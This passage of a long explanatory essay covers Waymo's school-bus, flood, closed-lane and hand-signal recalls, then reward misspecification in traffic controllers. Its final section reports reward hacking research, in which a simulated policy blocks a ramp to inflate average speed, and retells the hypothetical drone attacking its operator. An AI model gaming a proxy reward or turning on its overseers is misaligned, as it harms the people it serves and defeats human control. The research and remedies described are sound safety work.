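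Violations after 17 November are a fairer test, and there were several. On 1 December a car passed a bus that was loading students and had had its red lights on for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told FOX Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January 2026, which brought the total to 24. In early March, the Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets.

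| Count | Period | Who counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | May 2025 to January 2026 | Atlanta's school district | Blad |
| 12 | August to late October 2025 | Austin's school district | NewsNation |
| 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo, counting only citations related to the recalled behaviour | NHTSA |
| 19 | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Austin's school district | Austin ISD |
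| 24 | August 2025 to 12 January 2026 | Austin's school district | FOX 7 Austin |
| 25 | August 2025 to early March 2026 | Austin's school police | The Texas Tribune |

Before the update, Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Between 18 November and 14 January, the date of a further incident listed by federal investigators, it recorded six in just over eight weeks, or about 0.7 a week. But if schools were closed for three of those weeks for Thanksgiving and Christmas, the rate was about 1.1 per school week. With so few cases, a modest improvement is hard to distinguish from chance.

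The December recall delivered no new software. The remedy Waymo described in its filing was the update it had finished installing on 17 November. Some accounts nevertheless treat the recall as a second attempted repair, and Koopman counts it as another failed fix. The violations in December and January show that this one update did not prevent every illegal passing.

The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request and told NewsNation's local affiliate that it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance.

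A pause would have narrowed the operational design domain so that the cars no longer met a situation they handled badly. It would have worked whatever the cause of the violations, but Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day. Koopman suggests less restrictive options, such as avoiding bus stops at their scheduled times or treating every stopped school bus as if its signals were on. Waymo accepted a similar limit during a later problem with construction zones, when it restricted freeway driving until it had updated its software, according to NHTSA (2026).

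### Seven buses in a parking lot

In December the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered to help Waymo by providing buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Briefly's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School*, which excerpts a WIRED article, dates the session to mid-December and describes it as a "data collection" event at which Waymo recorded buses and their flashing lights.

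Flashing lights are harder to recognize in camera images than a painted sign. If a strobe is lit for a tenth of each cycle, a single image taken at a random moment has only a one-in-ten chance of showing it lit. The software therefore has to compare a series of images and handle flash patterns that differ between buses. Recordings of several makes of bus could help with that. They would help much less with the conflict Waymo described in its recall, because in those cases the car had already started to yield to the bus.

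The session also included only seven buses, a little over 1% of the district's fleet, and a parking lot does not reproduce a five-lane road where other drivers keep moving. These limits would matter more if Waymo relied on the recordings to train a model for street conditions than if it used them to check its software against particular light patterns.

"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. One of these became the best-documented case in Austin.

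### A wrong answer from Michigan

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. It had its red lights strobing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight. An empty Waymo was travelling the other way on the same undivided road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives the sequence:

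1. The Waymo stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo contacted remote assistance, a service through which a distant human advises a driverless car that asks for help. The prompt read, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
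6. The Waymo drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers. Nobody crashed.

This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car's software had not determined whether the bus's signals were on, and it sent the question to a human agent, who answered incorrectly. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to avoid blocking the bus. Investigators have not said what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or whether the passing traffic influenced the answer.

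The agent's error does not fully explain the outcome, because the car's policy also determined how much weight to give the answer. Suppose the software put the chance that the signals were on at 50%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 2%

If the software had started at 90%, the chance after a "No" would be about 16%. If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance that the bus is active exceeds about 0.1%, as in the earlier braking example. A single "No" should therefore not have been enough for the car to proceed in either case. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a second opinion or more waiting can be worthwhile when a mistake could injure a child and a delay would last perhaps a minute.

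NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this in a letter dated 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency requested details of the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria the car or an agent used to decide that the car could proceed.

### Did the training fail?

The WIRED article says that Waymo's cars "struggled for months to learn how to stop for school buses." Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning."

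This fairly describes what the district saw, but it goes beyond the evidence as a claim about machine learning. Robotaxis do not learn directly from tickets. According to Waymo, the cars' behaviour changed when the company deployed a new release. The cars could therefore keep repeating an error because a model had learned badly, because engineers had not found the cause, or because a correction had not yet reached the fleet.

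The violations after the parking-lot session also do not show that training on the recordings failed. In November, Waymo took 18 days to install an urgent correction in every car after deciding on it, even though its engineers had already developed the change. A violation on 19 December, so soon after the mid-December session, is therefore weak evidence of whether the recordings helped. After the 12 January violation, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was still "reviewing these learnings" from the session. In February its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that Waymo was "incorporating those learnings into our systems", according to Medill on the Hill (2026). Waymo did not make clear in either statement whether it had trained a model on the recordings, used them as a test or adjusted a rule, or when any resulting software reached the cars.

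Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the November update, without giving a rate. The Austin tickets offer some support, though the clearest change came after mid-January. If the 25th ticket was for the incident on 14 January, Waymo received no more in the seven weeks to early March. At the earlier rate of 0.7 a week, a gap that long would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Some tickets may not have arrived yet, so the true gap could be shorter. If the drop is real, the cause could have been software based on the December recordings, new instructions for remote agents or different routes.

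### Waymo and human drivers

In its defence, Waymo said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January, Peña said the company was confident that its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

People often pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey by state school transport directors that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passings a year. In Austin, Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations the district had issued by mid-January, or about 0.3%. On East Oltorf Street, people drove five of the six vehicles that broke the law.

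But comparing total violations favours Waymo because it has so few cars. Koopman estimates that it had about 200 in Austin, so 24 violations come to 12 for every 100 cars, compared with roughly one for every 100 human-driven cars. Comparing violations per car is biased against Waymo, because each robotaxi drives much further than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply around 1,000 miles per robotaxi each week. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, adjusting for distance cuts the gap from twelvefold to threefold. This adjustment may favour Waymo too much, since commuters do much of their driving when school buses are running.

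The most important comparison is how often Waymo's cars and human drivers fail when they meet a school bus with its signals on. Peña spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If that means 2,000 to 9,000 encounters for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, and Austin's 200 cars had a proportional share, they met roughly 130 to 600 school buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they failed in roughly one in 90 to one in 400 encounters. The failure rate at active signals would be higher if Waymo's "encounters" include buses with their signals off. No matching figure exists for Austin's human drivers, so the evidence establishes neither Waymo's claim to be better than them nor Koopman's claim that it is perhaps ten times worse.

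Pickford compared Waymo with human drivers on repeat offences. About 98% of people who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo received 25 tickets, but its cars all ran the same software, so treating the company as one offender is a little like counting 200 drivers as one person. The comparison still has some merit, because a company that can correct its whole fleet with one update should stop repeating an error sooner than 200 separate drivers would.

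### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, which was involved in the 2025 recall. NHTSA will also investigate what caused the incidents after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

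NHTSA said it had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is confidential. Austin's tickets to early March show the opposite pattern, with 19 before that date and about six after it, so NHTSA has probably counted many incidents that Austin did not ticket.

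The cars could have improved even if most of the incidents came after the update. Suppose NHTSA counted 30 incidents in the three months before the update and 45 in the nine school months after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had halved from ten to five. A longer earlier period would make the comparison worse for Waymo, and in December 2025 NHTSA had asked the company for reports going back three years.

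Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports. If true, this is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where every school bus has cameras. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, so in a city without cameras on its buses, a robotaxi could pass one illegally without getting a ticket. The period also includes the summer holidays.

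Measuring the change would require counts of violations and of encounters with stopped school buses before and after each software release. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but the only public figure is Peña's "thousands" a week.

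## Waymo's robotaxis in closed lanes and on flooded roads

The school bus recall involved both a wrong prediction and a wrong order of priorities. Such errors are easier to tell apart in two Waymo recalls from spring 2026. In one, a car detected floodwater and drove into it. In the other, some cars passed road-closure signs without recognising them, and others drove between traffic cones for reasons Waymo only partly explained.

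### Water the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. Waymo described the incident in a recall filing for 3,791 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo said the defect was that on faster roads a car might "slow but not stop" when it detected a potentially impassable flooded lane.

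The car had at least partly recognised the hazard. Cameras and lidar detect the surface of water much better than its depth, so the software may have had only a rough estimate of the danger. The main failure was the policy's response to an uncertain warning. Slowing down makes sense in shallow water, where the tyres may lose their grip, but deep water can stall or float even a slow car.

Slowing may look like a safe compromise between stopping and carrying on. To see when it is one, let q be the probability that the water is impassable. Count stopping as a cost of 1, crossing passable water slowly as 0.1 and driving into impassable water as 500. Slowing is then better than stopping only if

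0.1 × (1 − q) + 500 × q < 1

which requires q to be below about 0.18%. These costs are invented, but software that flags water as potentially impassable has presumably put the probability well above that. Stopping on a fast road also risks a collision from behind, which might explain why the defect was limited to faster roads. Waymo did not give a reason in the filing, and it did not mention training data.

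### Signs in Phoenix and cones near San Francisco

The second recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo listed 13 incidents in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six took place in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo said the cars did not recognise the signs.

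The other seven took place in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Cars entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from the open one. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. This wording does not specify how many of the seven cars made each error.

Waymo did not name the other hazards. Koopman suggests in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a car might use a closed road to get around backed-up traffic. Passenger Elliot Slade's account is consistent with this. According to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, he was riding along Highway 101 when his Waymo reached a construction zone. He said it first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight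 away", with a highway patrol car in pursuit. SFist (2026) reported that Slade posted about the ride in the week of the Bay Area incidents, but neither outlet confirms that his car was one of the seven.

If a car has to leave its lane and other drivers don't let it in, it can stop in fast traffic or find another way through. If its policy assigns a very high risk to stopping on a freeway, the car may drive through a gap between cones instead, especially if its interpretation of the cones is uncertain. The empty lane beyond the cones could then lead it to speed up.

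The right repair depends on whether the car misread the lane or misjudged the priorities. The braking rule from the Tempe example applies here, with p as the software's estimate of the probability that a lane is closed, H as the harm of entering a closed lane and F as the harm of refusing an open one. The car should stay out if p exceeds F / (F + H). The table compares two invented cars before and after engineers raise the priority of avoiding closed lanes.

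| Estimate that the lane is closed | H is 10 times F (threshold 9%) | H is 100 times F (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (detects cones but is unsure) | Enters | Stays out |
| 0.1% (misses the signs) | Enters | Enters |

The new priority corrects the car that detected the cones but not the one that missed the signs. To keep the second car out by changing priorities alone, engineers would have to set H to about 1,000 times F, and the car would then avoid open lanes whenever it calculated even a slight chance that they were closed.

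Xu and colleagues had already looked for construction zones when they built Waymo's dataset, so the hazard was foreseen. But Waymo has not said whether too few training examples caused the failures in Phoenix or the Bay Area.

### The June update and the autumn incidents

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the spring and returned to full freeway service both times. The closures then caught its cars again.

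| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its awareness of closures and its response to them |
| 18 May | Seven incidents in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software across the fleet |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service |
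| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo makes a further update |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By 18 November | Waymo suspends freeway service nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Koopman counts the construction-zone recall as Waymo's third failed quick fix, and notes that the company took no apparent action immediately after the first incident on 11 April. The April measures seem to have been too narrow, because they dealt with freeway closures that cars had entered by driving past signs on a ramp, while the cars in May entered from the next lane.

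The June software was broader. According to NHTSA, it improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them more appropriately against other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Slowing down helps even if the car recognizes the zone late, because workers have more time to get out of the way. Waymo also improved its identification of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. In the first version of its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo had promised only unspecified software improvements and "additional operational protocols".

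Waymo began to resume freeway service four days before the last cars had the new software. It did not state in the filing whether it kept the remaining cars off freeways during those days.

The recall documents list no closed-lane incidents between late June and October. This is weak evidence that the update helped, since nobody has published how many closures the cars encountered in that time. Also, 15 of the 16 incidents with a known date happened on three days, so a few months without an incident could partly be luck.

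The clusters suggest a simple additional safeguard. When one car enters a closed lane, others with the same software may follow, so Waymo could close that stretch to the whole fleet as soon as the first car reports a problem. This is the same idea as holding Amazon's second drone after the first stopped sending data. The three cars on 9 November were evidently the ones that KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes entering a single closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. If they arrived minutes apart, closing the stretch after the first report could have stopped the second and third, but no published account gives their arrival times.

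Three days earlier, Waymo had updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The word "exposure" suggests that the update kept cars away from closures rather than teaching them to recognise cones, though the quotation is too short to be sure. Wilkins also quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes this description to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but links it to the recall report. If Waymo wrote it, the company emphasised recognition more there than in its June explanation.

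*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the closed-lane recall, numbered 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation, because only those cars could drive on freeways without a human driver. Public accounts do not break down the autumn incidents by generation, so it is unclear whether the newer system had more trouble than the older one.

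### Police signals and traffic breaks

The day after the Burlingame incidents, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Officers use these breaks to clear debris or slow drivers before they reach a crash. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

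The June update improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway may not have met that condition. Neither the DMV nor Waymo has said publicly whether the car failed to recognise the traffic break or recognised it but prioritised getting past slow traffic.

Waymo's other November recall also covers 4,488 vehicles and concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Chinese summary of the recall notice, 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), specifies that after first stopping for an officer's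 hand signal, a car might not remain stopped and could enter the intersection without permission.

These cars recognised the signal and gave it enough priority to stop, but they did not keep obeying it. A driver who sees a truck pass in front of an officer assumes that the officer is still there and still wants traffic to wait. Software that relies too heavily on its latest view may find no officer and return to an ordinary rule, such as going on a green light. Uber's software made a related error in Tempe when it dropped a pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo may have had a different problem, since neither account explains how its software treated the hidden officer.

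The software needs a rule for when an officer's instruction expires, or it needs to ask remote assistance. If the car obeyed the last instruction until it received a new one, it would block the intersection when an officer finished directing traffic and left without signalling to it.

Hogan argues that driving is partly a social behaviour and that no set of traffic rules covers every improvised instruction. That seems right for traffic breaks, which confused him too when he first encountered one. The hidden officer is a simpler case, because the car only needs to remember that a person it can't see may still be there.

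The two accounts give different dates for the correction. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, while according to the Chinese summary, the recall covers only software from before a 17 September update. Both could be correct if Waymo released the software in September and took until November to install it in every car.

### Changing the software or shrinking the domain

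In 2026, Waymo changed how its cars behave, as it did in June, and also narrowed their operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to deal with floods, and it excluded a whole type of road to deal with closed lanes.

Restricting the cars' operating domain is faster than updating their software. Waymo restricted all the cars in the flood recall on the day of the incident, before it had a software remedy. The June software reached the first cars four weeks after the May restriction and the last cars 13 days later. A restriction, like the pause that Austin's school district requested, also works even if no one knows why the cars failed.

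A restriction works only if someone can draw its boundary in advance. Waymo had to exclude all freeways, even though the great majority of lanes were open, because a car would have to recognise a closed lane to obey a restriction on closed lanes alone. Road agencies know about planned closures such as those in Phoenix, so a map could mark them, but the map would be wrong whenever a crew started early or moved its cones. Amazon's rooftop scans had the same weakness.

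The flood restrictions also have gaps. A burst water main can flood a road in dry weather, and maps can exclude only roads that someone expects to flood. Waymo's interim remedy changed where and when the cars drove but not how they responded to water, so a car that reached a flooded high-speed road could still slow down and drive into the water. Waymo said it was developing a final remedy, and on 11 May the regulator told it to describe that remedy in an amended report (NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)).

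Passengers bear much of the burden of a smaller domain. Waymo's freeway service cut ride times in the Bay Area by as much as 50%, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, so without freeways some trips may take twice as long. The cars spend that extra time on streets with more pedestrians, cyclists and school buses, which shifts some of the risk to those streets. None of the sources measures how much. A restriction can also conflict with other instructions. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police send it down a detour that leads onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use.

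Changing the software lets the service continue and can correct the policy itself, but it may introduce new errors. A car that slows whenever it might be in a construction zone will sometimes slow unnecessarily in fast traffic. Giving construction zones more priority also gives other hazards relatively less. Engineers can't be sure that a change has worked until the cars have encountered enough closures.

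The two remedies work best together, with a restriction protecting the public while engineers prepare and test the software. Waymo took this approach in May and June, starting with the restriction. The difficult decision was when to lift it, and the autumn incidents suggest that Waymo did so before the software could handle every kind of closure its cars would meet.

### Twenty-four incidents without a collision

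In a statement that Wilkins reproduces, Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* also reports none in the 13 spring incidents. Neither group of incidents includes the collision that led to the hand-signal recall.

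The lack of collisions suggests that the cars can avoid objects once they are in a closed lane, but 24 incidents are too few to show that entering one is safe. Even if each incident carried a 12% chance of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24. The evidence is weaker still because this calculation treats the incidents as independent, and several cars entering the same closure are not. A low overall crash rate does not show that entering closed lanes is safe either, as the million-trip example showed.

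California's DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED reports that the agency considered the earlier restrictions and corrections after the May incidents, and that it will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo says it is working with the state to resume service. The company plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as service, so in California that plan may depend on whether the order applies to cars with a specialist aboard.

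Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes, without a single entry, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. The encounters would have to include ramp signs, gaps between cones and other layouts, because success at one kind of closure is weak evidence of success at another. Some could be simulated, provided the cars respond to simulated cones as they do to real ones.

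## Traffic control systems that optimise the wrong quantity

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes that the company wanted them to avoid. In traffic control, the objective itself can be the problem, because city officials have many goals for their streets but can cheaply measure progress on only some of those goals.

### What a traffic controller measures

An urban AI controller is software that uses sensor data to estimate what is happening in part of a city, then acts to improve some measured quantity. The most familiar kind runs traffic lights. Engineers began developing adaptive signals, which respond to road sensors, in the mid-20th century, but most American signals still run on a timer, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*.

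Surtrac, an adaptive system from Carnegie Mellon University, has run traffic signals in Pittsburgh since 2012. Cameras or radar detect approaching traffic. The software at each intersection predicts when groups of vehicles will arrive, schedules green lights to keep waits short, and sends neighbouring intersections a forecast of the traffic heading their way. "City brains", such as the one Alibaba built for Hangzhou, China, combine camera feeds and other data from a whole city and can adjust many signals together. Researchers have also used a few automated cars to influence the speed of the traffic behind them.

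All of these systems need a number to improve, such as waiting time, stops, speed or fuel. For a system that learns from rewards, choosing the wrong number is reward misspecification. (Surtrac computes its schedules rather than learning them from rewards, but its objective can miss the city's purpose in the same way.) In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt distinguished three ways in which this happens:

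- The reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, for example by counting fuel too little against journey time.
- It replaces one quantity with another that seems to express the same idea, such as average speed for journey time.
- It covers too small an area or too short a period. A city that measures congestion only on highways may push it onto side streets.

### The blocked ramp

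Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested such rewards in several simulated tasks, including a highway joined by a ramp. Most of the cars followed a model of human driving, while a single learned policy controlled a small number of autonomous cars to keep traffic moving. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the policy receives 50 numbers describing the traffic and outputs ten numbers that control the autonomous cars at each of 300 steps.

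The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded speed. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the weights of the two rewards:

proxy reward = 1 × speed + 1 × acceleration + 0.1 × headway

true reward = 1 × commute time + 1 × acceleration + 0.1 × headway

The system is trained on a proxy reward, and the true reward is used only to judge the result. The two differ in one term. The true reward includes a score for commute time, which falls as commutes get longer, and the proxy replaces it with a score for speed. Both also score headway, the gap to the car in front. Replacing commute time with speed looks harmless because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

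The policy stopped autonomous cars on the ramp, which blocked the cars behind them. With no cars merging, highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

Stopping some cars can raise the average speed. Suppose 95 cars are on a five-mile stretch of highway, five more fill the ramp, and the controller doesn't count cars queuing on the streets behind the ramp.

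| | Cars | Speed if ramp cars merge | Speed if ramp cars are held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 95 | 58 mph | 60 mph |
| Ramp | 5 | 30 mph | 0 mph |
| Average | 100 | 56.6 mph | 57.0 mph |

A policy rewarded for average speed will hold drivers on the ramp, which raises average speed but also increases total travel time. Each highway driver saves about ten seconds over the five miles. About 19 of them complete the stretch every minute, so together they save about 200 minutes in an hour. In the same hour, the five drivers on the ramp lose 300 minutes, and the uncounted drivers behind them lose more.

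Everything in this example works normally, and the policy interprets the traffic correctly. More varied training would probably not help, because adding more trucks, rain or rush-hour traffic would leave the incentive in place wherever the highway slowdown from merging lowers the average by more than the ramp cars raise it.

### Larger models and sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also tested the effect of making the system more capable by varying model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true one. In the merging task, smaller models let cars join the highway, while larger ones learned to block them.

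In some experiments the change was abrupt. The agents behaved acceptably up to a certain level of capability, but beyond it they switched to a different strategy and the true reward fell sharply. The paper calls these shifts phase transitions.

The invented highway offers one possible explanation for a sudden change in behaviour. If a policy only half adopts the blocking strategy, so that ramp cars merge at 10 mph and force highway traffic down to 55 mph, the average speed falls to 52.8 mph. That is worse than either normal merging or a full blockade, so small improvements won't lead a policy from one to the other. A policy that can plan or explore further may find the higher-scoring blockade and switch to it abruptly.

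This makes such systems difficult to test. A city could test a small controller, find no problem, and then install a larger model with the same reward that behaves quite differently. The average speed on the city's dashboard would improve just as the policy went wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed looking for abnormal behaviour instead of relying on the reward, and offered several simple detectors as a starting point.

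### Attempts to repair the reward

The obvious repair is to count the ramp separately. The merging controller in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) has a reward with one term for average speed on the highway and another for average speed in the merging lane. In the invented example, a single average gives ramp speed about 5% of the weight of highway speed, because there are five ramp cars for every 95 on the highway. Merging becomes the better choice once that weight exceeds

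(60 − 58) / (30 − 0) ≈ 6.7%

With equal weights, merging scores higher, by 88 to 60. The same reward also includes a term for the time vehicles spend below a minimum speed. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues and cars stuck near the end of the acceleration lane. These terms deal directly with the blocked ramp, but they work because the designers already knew cars could get stuck there.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for a fix that doesn't require designers to foresee the exploit. They first asked why average speed had seemed a sensible reward. When they simulated cars driving much as people do, speed was correlated with commute time. But people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation couldn't be used to predict what would happen if they did. Optimising for speed led the policy into situations where the correlation no longer held, so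 the policy itself caused the distribution shift.

They define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, here the human-like driver. It occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour:

training objective = proxy reward − λ × √(χ² divergence from the base policy)

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action. It grows very quickly when the trained policy does something the base policy almost never does, such as parking on a ramp. The theory sets the penalty strength λ in proportion to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under human-like driving. This factor is 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.95 at r = 0.3, so the weaker proxy needs a penalty about twice as strong.

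| Policy in the merging task | True reward, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The policy trained without the penalty did about 25 times worse than the human-like driver, while the policy trained with it did about twice as well as that driver and came close to one trained on the true reward. These are medians over five training runs. They overstate the penalty's benefit a little, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that scored best on the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that designers who don't know the true reward cannot choose that way.

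Liu and colleagues instead train the policy for the worst case. Among all rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy, they find the one under which the current policy performs worst, and then train the policy to do as well as possible under that reward. On the merging task and others, this gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. Designers still have to assume a value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best one.

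Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the flawed reward and learn a correction to it. They compare runs of the trained policy with runs of a reference policy that copies a few examples of human driving, and collect judgements about which run is better. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the flawed reward had overrated. On the merging task, the method matched or beat every alternative tested by the end of training, although its advantage was less clear than on the other tasks. The judgements came from the true reward function, not from people, and a person who watched only the highway might well have preferred the run with the blocked ramp.

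Having a language model write the reward doesn't reliably solve the problem. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for the merging task from written descriptions. They scored each reward by how closely its ranking of simulated runs matched the intended ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. When the intended objective was average speed alone, which leads to a blocked ramp, a realistic description produced a score of 0.94 and a highly detailed one produced 1.00. When the objective balanced speed against safe distances, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.17. A reward that scores 0.27 puts about 64% of pairs of runs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

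A more famous story about a misspecified reward is hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone attacked its human operator when the operator refused permission to strike. When it lost points for that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a real test. Hamilton then said he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. The story follows the same logic as the blocked ramp, but the ramp result came from training an actual policy.

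### Pittsburgh's signals and people on foot

There are few documented failures of this kind in deployed traffic controllers. No published account of the systems in Pittsburgh, Boston, Hangzhou or Nashville describes a controller that held some road users back indefinitely to improve its score. Real signals operate under constraints that the simulated cars lacked, such as maximum waiting times and fixed crossing phases, and police would soon respond to a car parked on a real ramp. But a milder failure, in which a controller helps one group slightly by delaying another, would be hard to detect in figures that cover only the group it helps.

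Surtrac's early results mostly concern vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that the pilot, which began with nine intersections in the East Liberty neighbourhood, cut vehicle waiting time by 40% and emissions by 20%. The city and the state later invested $30 million in adaptive signals, and The Pitt News' *Traffic signals get smart* reported worries that they might be less convenient for pedestrians. Stan Caldwell, who directed the university's transport research programme, told TribLive that researchers were still working out how to make the signals respond to pedestrians and cyclists. In a 2015 online discussion, *PG CMU stoplight synchronization works*, one cyclist wondered whether anyone was measuring the cross streets in the same way.

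It is easy to see how a pedestrian could lose out. Someone who reaches a crossing at a random moment waits on average

average wait = (red time)² / (2 × cycle length)

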